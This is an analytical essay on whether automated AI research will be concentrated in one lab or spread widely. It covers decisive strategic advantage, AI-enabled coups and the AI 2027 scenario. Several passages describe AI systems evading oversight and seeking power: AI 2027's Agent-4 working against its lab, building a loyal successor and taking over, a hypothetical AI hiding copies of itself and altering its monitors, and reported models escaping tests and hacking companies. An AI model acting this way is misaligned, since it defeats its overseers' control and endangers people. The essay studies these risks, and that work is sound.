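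In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one actor could gain a decisive advantage even in a "soft" takeoff, though many people assume that this would require a very fast one. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's view that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) had considered the same possibility earlier.

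Kokotajlo's argument relied on military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. He borrowed chess's rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. None conquered the world of its own time, because other great powers were never that far behind. But if progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then. At 100 times the speed, less than four months would be enough, and technology companies often have leads that long.

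Some readers doubted the history. One replied that the German army would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the industry of the time couldn't have supplied it. The same reader noted that American forces in Afghanistan had weapons roughly thirty years ahead of their opponents', yet the invasion ended in political defeat. In the discussion below Grace's summary, another reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had also benefited from disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too. That is a fair reply, but it also means that technology alone doesn't explain the conquests.

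### Kokotajlo's correction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo describes a more serious mistake that he later found in his own argument. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates faster, the same number of secret ideas amounts to a shorter lead in time.

Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year. A lab three years ahead has 300 that nobody else knows. If progress becomes ten times faster, others can produce 300 ideas in less than four months, so the lab needs 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. How long that takes depends on how much of the new research it does itself. A lab that finds 10% of the new ideas, keeps them all secret and gets the rest from public sources would add 100 secret ideas a year, so it would need 27 years to find the other 2,700. A lab that finds 30% would need nine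 years.

At 100 times the original speed, the lab that finds 30% of the ideas would have its 3,000 secret ideas in about eleven months, and they would give it a lead of less than four months. By Kokotajlo's rule, a lead of that length could be decisive. These figures are invented and favor the lab, because they assume that nobody steals or rediscovers its ideas and that its rivals keep no secrets.

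Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A frontier lab might do 20% of all AI research, as in the earlier example of five equal labs, but its share of strategically relevant research would be much smaller if that included research on weapons and manufacturing.

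The replies in 2019 focused on whether a lab could afford to keep its technology to itself. Kokotajlo had pointed out that DeepMind went years without making a profit because its parent company paid its bills. Wei Dai doubted that even Google could keep funding a lab this way once AI was transforming the economy, because research would cost so much. But Dai noted that a lab could earn money without giving away its technology if it sold AI services with controls to stop customers using them for AI research. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in much the same form in 2026.

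Christiano thought companies that traded would outgrow a company that hoarded, because they could spend their income on computers and other people's inventions. However, he agreed that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead of the others and "eventually be able to win a war handily". Kokotajlo suggested that a government could fund a secret AI project by taxing the fast-growing economy. A state, or a lab with a state's support, is therefore a much stronger candidate for a decisive advantage than a company on its own.

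### Turning a lead into power

The most direct route to a decisive advantage is military, and nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study national security, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically superior country can force on its adversaries. To escape that limit, the country would have to destroy or disable nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could fire them. AI might help find missiles or break into the networks that connect leaders to them. But Rodriguez, who interviewed the two researchers, explains in a summary that nobody can test such an attack on the real target, and that even a 95% effective attack, which would leave 15 of 300 warheads intact, would be an enormous gamble.

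Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could remove this protection. The two positions are compatible if the lead is large enough, since Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case depends on deterrence surviving. Lawfare warns that countries afraid of losing their deterrent will take big risks to keep it, and IAPS expects China to believe that it would be almost completely disempowered if only the US had superintelligence. A country that believes this has a reason to act before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. Nuclear deterrence might therefore stop an attempt at domination and still fail to prevent a war.

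A leader could also try to win economically. Forethought treats outgrowing the rest of the world as a route that need not involve aggression or break any international norm, but its analysis sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. Those countries would have years to consider intervening if the leader had to build mines, factories and power stations. RAND contrasts two views of an early lead in artificial general intelligence. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, as they have with earlier technologies. In the other, the leader uses its advantage to limit its rivals' ability to compete. To do this, the leader would need both good research and control of something its rivals need.

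A company would also have to protect its assets from seizure. In the discussion under Grace's summary, a reader suggested that an AI project could steal from the rest of the world instead of outproducing it. Christiano thought it much more likely that others would take an economically dominant firm's assets by force. Labs have no armies, and their data centres are large, easy to find and within some government's reach.

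### Taking over from inside

A company doesn't have to defeat a government if it can gain control of it. In the review of his argument, Kokotajlo says he was imagining a corporation that, with AI's help, took over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than one at war with the United States. He usually also assumed that AI systems had already taken over the corporation.

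*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Taking over a country has always required help from many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep offices running and engineers have to maintain equipment. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that can do all these jobs would remove the need to persuade them.

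A research lead could give one actor a decisive advantage in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them. Military robots running those models could then pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Senior people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers. A lab that kept its automated researchers in-house would already have created the conditions for this kind of exclusive use. Apollo Research's report on internal deployment, by Stix and colleagues, raises a similar concern.

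A coup requires a different kind of lead from the one Bostrom described. A group attempting one has to be ahead of the courts, police, armed forces and journalists who could stop it in one country, but not ahead of every other lab in the world. A lab only a month ahead of its closest competitor could therefore be dangerous if its own government used much weaker AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that match these dangers:

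- AI companies should make and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, including rules that bind their own leaders.
- They should check models for secret loyalties.
- They should share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access.
- Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

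A lab could share access to its best model without selling it to everyone. It could give the model to a legislature, a court and an outside auditor while the public had an older one. But these institutions would need enough computing power, and staff able to use the model well. Rules are harder to rely on, since the people who enforce them might be the ones planning a coup.

The plotters would also run the risk that their AI had goals of its own and kept the power it seized. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could hardly use many people to supervise it. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would make a takeover by the AI itself more likely.

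### The state as referee and player

Governments can interrupt a lab's rise long before it has a decisive advantage. Bostrom expected that large powers would want to monitor or take over AI projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. According to Grace, Bostrom thought big projects would be easy to watch but small, secret ones might escape notice. The frontier labs of 2026 are very big projects. Officials can see a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, although they would find it harder to tell what the model inside it has learned to do.

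A reader in the same discussion noted that a government can nationalise the most successful project more easily than it can ban all of them. Nationalisation would stop the company from dominating, but it would hand the company's lead to people who already had an army, a police force and the power to tax. If the president or prime minister controlled the only highly capable AI, the danger of a coup might increase, so government intervention is safest when courts and legislators can still limit what the government does.

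The spread of research methods also affects which actors can dominate. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that if every developer had the same algorithms, the lead would depend on computing power and perhaps data. Influence would follow existing wealth and political power more closely, since rich actors can buy computers and governments can partly control them. But if computers were plentiful and only one last insight was missing, published research would improve a small group's chances of finding it. Today's labs compete fiercely for chips, so the first scenario seems to fit better for now.

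### One hoarder, several hoarders or many customers

The balance of power depends less on whether labs hoard their best AI than on how many labs have nearly equal AI. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 100, 95 and 90 on some scale, and the best model the public can use is at 40. All three labs are hoarding, but the leader is only 5 points ahead of its closest rival, so the outcome is still multipolar.

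| | One lab hoards | Several near-equal labs hoard | Labs sell services widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the best AI | One lab | A few labs | The sellers, with customers somewhat behind |
| Who can resist the leader | Governments and suppliers, with weaker AI | The other labs, and any government they help | Rival sellers, and customers while they have access |
| Likeliest route to dominance | A growing lead, or control of a government | A merger, collusion, or one state taking over several labs | Customers' dependence on one seller |
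| What prevents it | Early intervention or shared access | Labs staying close and independent | Several good suppliers |

The first case, in which one lab keeps its automated research to itself, is the most dangerous by this measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the lab will win. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which competitors soon catch up with the first artificial general intelligence and current governments take it "in their stride". The lab would have to convert its lead into power before competitors caught up, while still depending on outsiders for chips and electricity.

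Several labs that kept automated research to themselves would limit one another's power, but they wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else. Bostrom compares a world of competing AI systems without a strong state to seventeenth-century Europe, with the AI systems as the powerful countries and human populations as small principalities hoping a strong ally would keep them safe. The balance between labs could also end suddenly. If three near-equal labs were all American, the US government could take over all three and become a single actor with most of the world's best AI. Counting companies could therefore greatly overstate how widely power is spread.

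Selling services lets many more people use capable AI. Grace notes that an AI system's copies could together be more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different customers would use them for different ends. This usually happens with a new technology. But a customer who rents AI doesn't control it, and the seller can raise the price, block some uses or cut the customer off.

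The harm to a customer from losing access to a model depends on what else is available. Switching to a model a few months older would set the customer back more if AI were improving faster, and a customer with no other supplier would have to go back to human researchers. Open-weight models reduce this risk somewhat, but the customer still needs computers to run them.

Some people see this dependence as an advantage for their own side. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes the Trump administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" while offering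 AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Both plans would include selling AI widely, and buyers would have good reason to stay friendly with the seller.

Both a lab and its government can cut customers off. The US government did so in June, when it took Fable 5 off the market. A foreign company that relied on Claude for its research would have to consider the US government's plans as well as Anthropic's. It could reduce the risk of being cut off by using several suppliers, but only if no single government could cut off all of them.

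## What do the main scenarios assume about hoarding and spread?

Published scenarios of automated AI research differ over who besides its makers can use the best automated researcher, and how soon. In *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, one company keeps it in-house for most of the scenario's decisive year. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to reach people slowly, through products, and to improve partly because people use it.

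### One company in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The scenario is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation, and is based on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

OpenBrain sells its best model for most of 2026. Late in 2025 it finishes Agent-1, a model especially good at AI research, and uses it to make algorithmic progress 50% faster. When several competing models, including one with open weights, match OpenBrain's older public model, the company responds by releasing Agent-1.

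In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. The model triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and the safety team finds that it could probably hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites these dangers as its reason, but AI 2027 adds that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland also say in their notes to the scenario that Agent-2 is still improving quickly with more training, so there is little point in stopping to turn it into a product. Apart from China's spies, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do.

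| Model | First used inside OpenBrain | Copies | Pace of algorithmic progress | Who else gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Not given | 1.5×, later 2× | The public, in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | 3× | China, by theft, in February |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000, later 250,000 | 4×, rising to 10× by June | The public gets a weaker version in July, and close allies get limited access in August |
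| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | About 50× | Nobody |
| Agent-5 (if OpenBrain keeps racing) | November 2027 | 400,000 | Not given | Senior officials in December, the public by mid-2028 |

These speeds measure only improvements in algorithms, which the authors think provide about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. If algorithms improve four times as fast, overall progress is therefore only about twice as fast.

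The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. They speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold because coding soon stops being the bottleneck. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run its AI workforce and 25% to run experiments.

OpenBrain releases another product, Agent-3-mini, in July, when its American competitors put out models nearly as good as its own from January. Agent-3-mini is less capable than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that OpenBrain made it cheap so that serving customers wouldn't slow down its own work. Agent-3-mini comes four months after Agent-3. At four to ten times the normal pace, OpenBrain would have made 16 to 40 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time.

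Competition forces both releases. When OpenBrain is far enough ahead, it keeps its best model to itself, which fits the earlier argument that a lab with a long lead loses little revenue by selling an older model. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, thinks AI companies probably won't release many new models during an intelligence explosion. He says the result could be "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged".

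By September, OpenBrain has signs that Agent-4 is working against it. A whistleblower tells the newspapers, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company to decide whether to keep using the model. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AI that has taken over kills almost everyone. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down, switches to a safer way of building AI, and people stay in control.

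### What the authors have changed since

For more than a year after publication, events moved more slowly than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the forecast pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. In August, AI Futures Project estimated 70–90%.

METR's study of Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their minds about the dates. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on November 10, calculates that AI is making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecasting model, run less than three months earlier, had given at most a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

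All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.

The update relies heavily on METR's estimate, and the true speed-up could be closer to 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.2, close to what OpenBrain had in early 2026 (a 50% gain in algorithms makes overall progress about 25% faster). That would put reality most of a year behind the scenario instead of five months ahead.

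Eli Lifland, one of the main authors of *AI 2027*, has moved in the opposite direction on how many companies will lead. In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when he and his co-authors began writing in early 2024, so they assumed that one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the assumption would have meant rewriting the whole story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that they could have predicted it if they had realised that computing power would not be very concentrated.

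Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would probably narrow the gap between internal and public models, and that several companies could keep one another's power in check. But he also thought the race might become more dangerous because the companies don't trust each other, and that a government could still give one of them a decisive advantage by favouring it. Steven Veld wrote a scenario with more competitors, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which AI Futures Project published in January 2026.

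The November forecast therefore supports the dates in *AI 2027* much more than the story of a single company with a secret lead. METR's findings are probably a reason to take the scenario more seriously only on speed.

### AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the usual alternative to *AI 2027*. *Lab vs. Life*, an online comparison of the two, sets out the essay's four steps from research to wider effects:

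1. Researchers invent something, such as a new way to train models.
2. Companies turn it into products.
3. People and firms choose to use the products.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change to make better use of them.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, but researchers also need to learn from the later ones. A self-driving car company, for example, can't learn everything about real streets from laboratory work. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, while most of the world still uses older models.

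Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many delays between a new ability and its economic effects. Firms have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation, they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and advises governments to "improve resilience, promote diffusion".

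The essay does not predict that labs will sell their best research tools. It rejects a fast takeoff, so it does not describe what a lab with thousands of automated researchers would do with them. It gives a reason to think hoarding would matter less, which is that a lab that withholds a model loses what it could learn from customers. This is convincing for robots or medicine, but less so for AI research, where the lab can learn most from using the model itself.

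*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later companion to the essay, emphasises that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when a lab develops it. This distinction is useful for most products, but a lab that runs 300,000 copies of a model on its own code has deployed it, even if no customer ever uses it. OpenBrain's most dangerous decisions all concern this kind of internal deployment.

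A later talk on their website, *What will be left for us to work on?*, narrows the disagreement. The speaker defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any milestone in a lab could suddenly put everyone out of work.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes exactly that exception, so someone could accept both. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI is far beyond human experts by the end of 2027, but it still needs most of 2028 to build factories and reach a million new robots a month. The difference between one year and several decades is still enormous, and it depends mainly on whether AI that is very good at research can quickly learn to do everything else.

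### Could new evidence settle the disagreement?

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner and colleagues, describes a workshop on automated AI research held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some participants thought automation could lead to an explosion in AI's abilities. Others expected progress to run into tasks that AI couldn't do or experiments that took too long. Because the participants started from different views of how AI research works, Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would easily settle the disagreement.

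METR's twofold estimate could mark the start of an intelligence explosion if research feeds on itself. But a doubling would also occur if AI had automated the easy half of the work and was about to get stuck on the rest.

Evidence about release policy should be easier to interpret. Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, and if the lab tells them when its staff started using it, they can count the months between that date and the public release. The CSET participants could agree on the length of that delay even if they disagreed about everything else.

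### How the scenarios compare with 2026

| | Release policy | Lag | Leading actors | Role of the state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, racing | Sell widely, then withhold the best models | Four months or more, and often a weaker version | One US company, with China months behind | Protects the leader, then joins in supervising it | AI takes over and kills almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowing down | The same until October 2027 | The same until October 2027 | The same | Helps decide to slow down, then makes a deal with China | People keep control, with some luck |
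| *AI as Normal Technology* | Gradual, through products | Short for access, decades for the full effects | Many firms and users | Builds resilience and encourages use | Large but gradual change |
| Comprehensive AI Services | Many separate services | Not specified | Many, or one clear leader | Could favour either | Fast progress without a single all-purpose agent |
| Events up to December 2026 | Sell near-frontier models, but hold some back and block some research uses | About two months on average at Anthropic, sometimes longer | Several close competitors | US government limits some releases | Not yet known |

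It is too early to call the hoarding in *AI 2027* wrong, because OpenBrain doesn't begin withholding models until January 2027. During 2026 it sells its best model, as the real labs mostly did.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, earlier than OpenBrain withholds a model and for much the same stated reason. But Anthropic began selling a model of the same class in June, whereas OpenBrain never releases Agent-2.

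Real labs also face more competition than OpenBrain, the clear leader in *AI 2027*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was performing in the same tier as America's most expensive models. A lab that withheld its best model for six months might have little left to sell by the end. It would also give up more revenue than *AI 2027* projected. The scenario gave OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue in 2026, while Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year.

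Neither *AI 2027* nor Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* seems to anticipate a release like Fable 5's, with some AI research blocked. In *AI 2027*, the public gets the model, a weaker copy or nothing. Judged only by how many people use Claude, events would appear to be following the path in *AI as Normal Technology*, but a team trying to build a competing model might find them closer to *AI 2027*.

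### What depends on hoarding

The research speed-up in *AI 2027* doesn't require OpenBrain to withhold its models. It comes from using the models, which a lab can do while also selling them. Even at 250,000 copies, the AI workforce uses only 6% of the company's computing power. Customers would use some more, but they would also pay for new chips.

OpenBrain's lead doesn't depend entirely on secrecy. When China steals Agent-2, it gets much more than any paying customer would. Yet by August its leading company, DeepCent, is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much computing power. DeepCent's AI speeds up its algorithmic progress 10 times, compared with 25 times in America, because OpenBrain has moved on to better models. Renting the same model a few months late probably wouldn't close the gap, since stealing the weights doesn't.

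Selling Agent-4 wouldn't have made it trustworthy, because OpenBrain would have trained it the same way. Its goals go wrong because that training rewards success and the appearance of honesty. In the racing ending, OpenBrain gives its next model to members of Congress and military leaders, and later to the public. By then the AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, so wider access gives it more influence. Sharing a model among several institutions protects against a small group trying to seize power, but not against a model that deceives every institution using it.

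Hoarding does determine how late everyone else finds out what the AI can do. The public first hears of Agent-4 from a leak, a month after OpenBrain builds it, and America's allies discover that they have been looking at obsolete models. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before its release and quickly find that it could help amateurs design biological weapons, but nobody outside OpenBrain gets to test Agent-4. If OpenBrain had sold its models within two months of building them, many more people would have known roughly what its AI could do. Even so, with algorithmic progress running at fifty times the normal pace, a two-month delay would hide about eight years' worth of normal progress.

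The small committee's power also depends on one company being far ahead. Ten people can decide whether to stop Agent-4 because nobody else in America has anything like it. If three or four labs were at the same level, a vote at one of them would have much less effect. More competitors would be able to restrain a reckless lab, but a careful lab could no longer stop the race by slowing down.

If labs hoard their AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change would still hold, and might even become more accurate, because firms can't reorganise their work around a model they can't buy. Their safety advice would be harder to follow. They call attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands "brittle", because they depend on a single chokepoint, and would prefer to spread defences across society. But a hospital or power company defending itself against AI-assisted hackers needs AI nearly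 as good as the attackers'. If the best models stay inside the labs and someone steals one, the thief will have better AI than almost everyone defending against an attack.

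## Is concentrated or widely spread research automation safer?

Keeping automated AI research inside one or two labs makes some disasters less likely and others more likely, so whether it is safer depends largely on which harms a person fears most. Having fewer labs reduces the chances that one of them will be reckless, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single merged project in the West with several competing ones. They found it very unclear which would be better, but tentatively preferred several because one project would concentrate power.

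### Losing control of the AI

Stix and colleagues describe how a lab could lose control of an AI that nobody outside the lab knows about. Its developers tell it to improve AI research, and at first it succeeds, perhaps cutting training costs by two-thirds, so they give it more computing power and freedom. It then runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who disagree about its instructions. Whenever it quietly gets round one of these, its research goes faster, so training rewards the evasion along with the research. Eventually it might hide copies of itself or alter the systems that monitor it.

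This story is hypothetical, but a lab has reasons to be less careful with a model it keeps to itself. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a lab that sells a model has customers and a reputation to protect. A model can also harm outsiders before any of them can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both labs ran these tests without safeguards they use on public models.

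Oversight will also get harder as the number of AI researchers grows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers a lab could run once models are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a day of research takes a model about 500,000. That gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. In a lab with 2,000 human researchers, each would have to oversee at least 1,000 AI researchers.

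People would need AI to check most of this work, and nobody yet knows how to make AI do that reliably. Human researchers would also get less practice at finding problems themselves. If they missed a serious flaw in a model, that model could "poison" the development of its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call this "successor sabotage".

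Secrecy would leave very few people to catch flaws in an AI. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to judge whether a secret AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials to decide which of their worries to take seriously. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, then did the calculations and decided it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments about AI, with more speculation and fewer calculations. He also thinks a single mistake could be impossible to correct, because some flaws would lead the AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them.

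Outsiders may be more useful for making AI safe than for making it more capable. Bostrom points out that developers can more easily fool themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities. If they overestimate its abilities, they soon see it fail at something, but they may not find out that they overestimated its safety until it is too late.

Having more developers is a different matter. Suppose each team that inspects a model has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, and each lab that builds one has a 5% chance of losing control of it:

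| Number of independent groups | Chance that at least one inspector finds the flaw | Chance that at least one lab loses control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

These figures are invented, and real groups are never fully independent. Inspectors with the same tools will miss some of the same flaws, and labs that copy one another will make some of the same mistakes. But a lab can invite ten teams of inspectors even if no other lab builds the same AI.

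Bostrom doubts that if one lab lost control of its AI, other labs' systems would keep it in check, as some people hope. Systems built from similar code might share the same flaw, and open development makes similar code more likely. Even very different systems might not protect people. He notes that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

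### Racing and the time to be careful

A long lead gives a lab time to be careful. Bostrom imagines an AI that works but needs another six months of work before its developers can control it. A lab a year ahead could finish that work and still be first, but a lab one month ahead would probably lose its lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. It is also harder for all the competitors to agree to wait when there are more of them.

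The relevant lead is how long the leader could stop before a rival caught up. In Gan's race model, a leader six months ahead would have time for six months of safety work if its rival had far fewer chips, but not if the two had equal computing power. The top labs of 2026 seem to be less than six months apart. AI might also speed up the safety work, but the parts that need human judgement would speed up less.

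Labs can still pause during a close race. Gioino reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Based on the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that pause lasted eleven days, which is weak evidence that a lab would give up six months.

A leader might not use its lead to improve safety anyway. Stix and colleagues expect labs to replace each automated researcher as soon as they have a better one, which would leave little time for checks in between. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would start a race that someone could win by cutting corners. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, he calls the last-minute slowdown in the good ending of *AI 2027* a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim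 for.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that the race is already driving developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. In the same publication, Sarah Kreps suggests that faster development might be safer, because she thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives, when countries could misjudge one another. Her point about misjudgement seems right, but it supports telling rivals more about what AI can do at least as strongly as it supports faster development. Telling them more would reduce the uncertainty without leaving less time for safety work.

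Merging the Western labs would end the race between them, but it would also end any competition between them to be the safest, and Hadshar and Davidson are unsure how it would affect the race with China. Bostrom suggests a gentler approach, in which labs own shares in one another or make other commitments to share the benefits. A lab that would gain even from losing the race has less reason to take risks to win it. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, because a lab that sells its best model this year but can stop whenever it likes gives its rivals little reassurance.

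### Misuse and defence

Concentrated research automation is most clearly safer when the danger comes from users. Suppose one person in a million would use an AI to start a pandemic if it made that possible. A thousand vetted users would almost certainly not include such a person, but 100 million users would include about a hundred. A lab that keeps its model's weights can refuse dangerous requests, but a customer with an automated AI researcher might use it to train a new model without safeguards.

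Bostrom worries that some future technology will make attack much cheaper than defence. If enough independent groups could cheaply engineer a destructive organism that nobody could afford to protect against, one of them would eventually release it, perhaps by accident.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people can change this balance by spreading defensive technology. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid detection of infections by a factor of three, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, so a patient who would have infected 18 people would infect one. The individual figures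 are rough guesses, but none of these measures requires knowing who the attacker is.

Buterin makes a similar argument about software. If only attackers have an AI that is very good at finding bugs, they will find plenty, but if everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before they release the program. Buterin therefore thinks defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". By this reasoning, restricting AI may help make defence hopeless, even though the hopelessness of defence is a common argument for concentration.

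One reply in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* is that AI would also have to build the defences. In *AI 2027*, the best AI systems end up on the same side, so they could refuse to build a crucial defence or deliberately build a bad one. Buterin's plan therefore needs several strong AI systems that are independent of each other, and the scenario has none by then.

The balance also differs by field. Chan and colleagues note that attack and defence in computer security could both move at the speed of AI, although organisations may still be slow to install fixes. Defence is harder in biology because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. Wide access to an AI that finds software bugs is therefore likely to be safer than wide access to one that designs viruses.

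Delaying a model's release can help if defenders get the model first. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Acharya and Delaney propose using the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix weaknesses. The selected partners who got Claude Mythos Preview early had about two months for this, long enough to repair a lot of software but not to put air filters in every school. If a lab uses the delay only for its own research, defenders will be no better prepared when it ends.

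Buterin is a leading advocate of spreading technology, but he warns against decentralising AI without improving defences. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on what he calls decentralised and democratic defensive acceleration, he argues that this would leave the world at constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control by offering protection. One criticism of his earlier work that he found especially compelling was that superintelligence might arrive before anyone had built the defences. If making people legally liable for harm weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, which would restrict nearly everyone.

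### Theft and sabotage

A model that a lab keeps off the market can still be stolen. RAND's security scale for AI developers runs from level 1, which stops amateur hackers, to level 5, which should withstand the most capable governments. Acharya and Delaney report that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff but is not enough to stop a determined state. Actual lapses have been less sophisticated than a state attack. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models.

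Keeping a lab's best model internal makes it more valuable to steal. A thief gains about two months of progress if customers can use a model two months behind the lab's best, but two years if the lab has sold nothing new for that long. The theft could also destroy the lead that was supposed to give the lab time to be careful.

A few labs are easier to guard than many. If each lab independently has an 80% chance of keeping its weights safe for a year, the chance that five labs all do so is only 33%. Hadshar and Davidson aren't sure that merging labs would help as much as this suggests. A merged project could afford better security, but it might have more staff and equipment to protect, and might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

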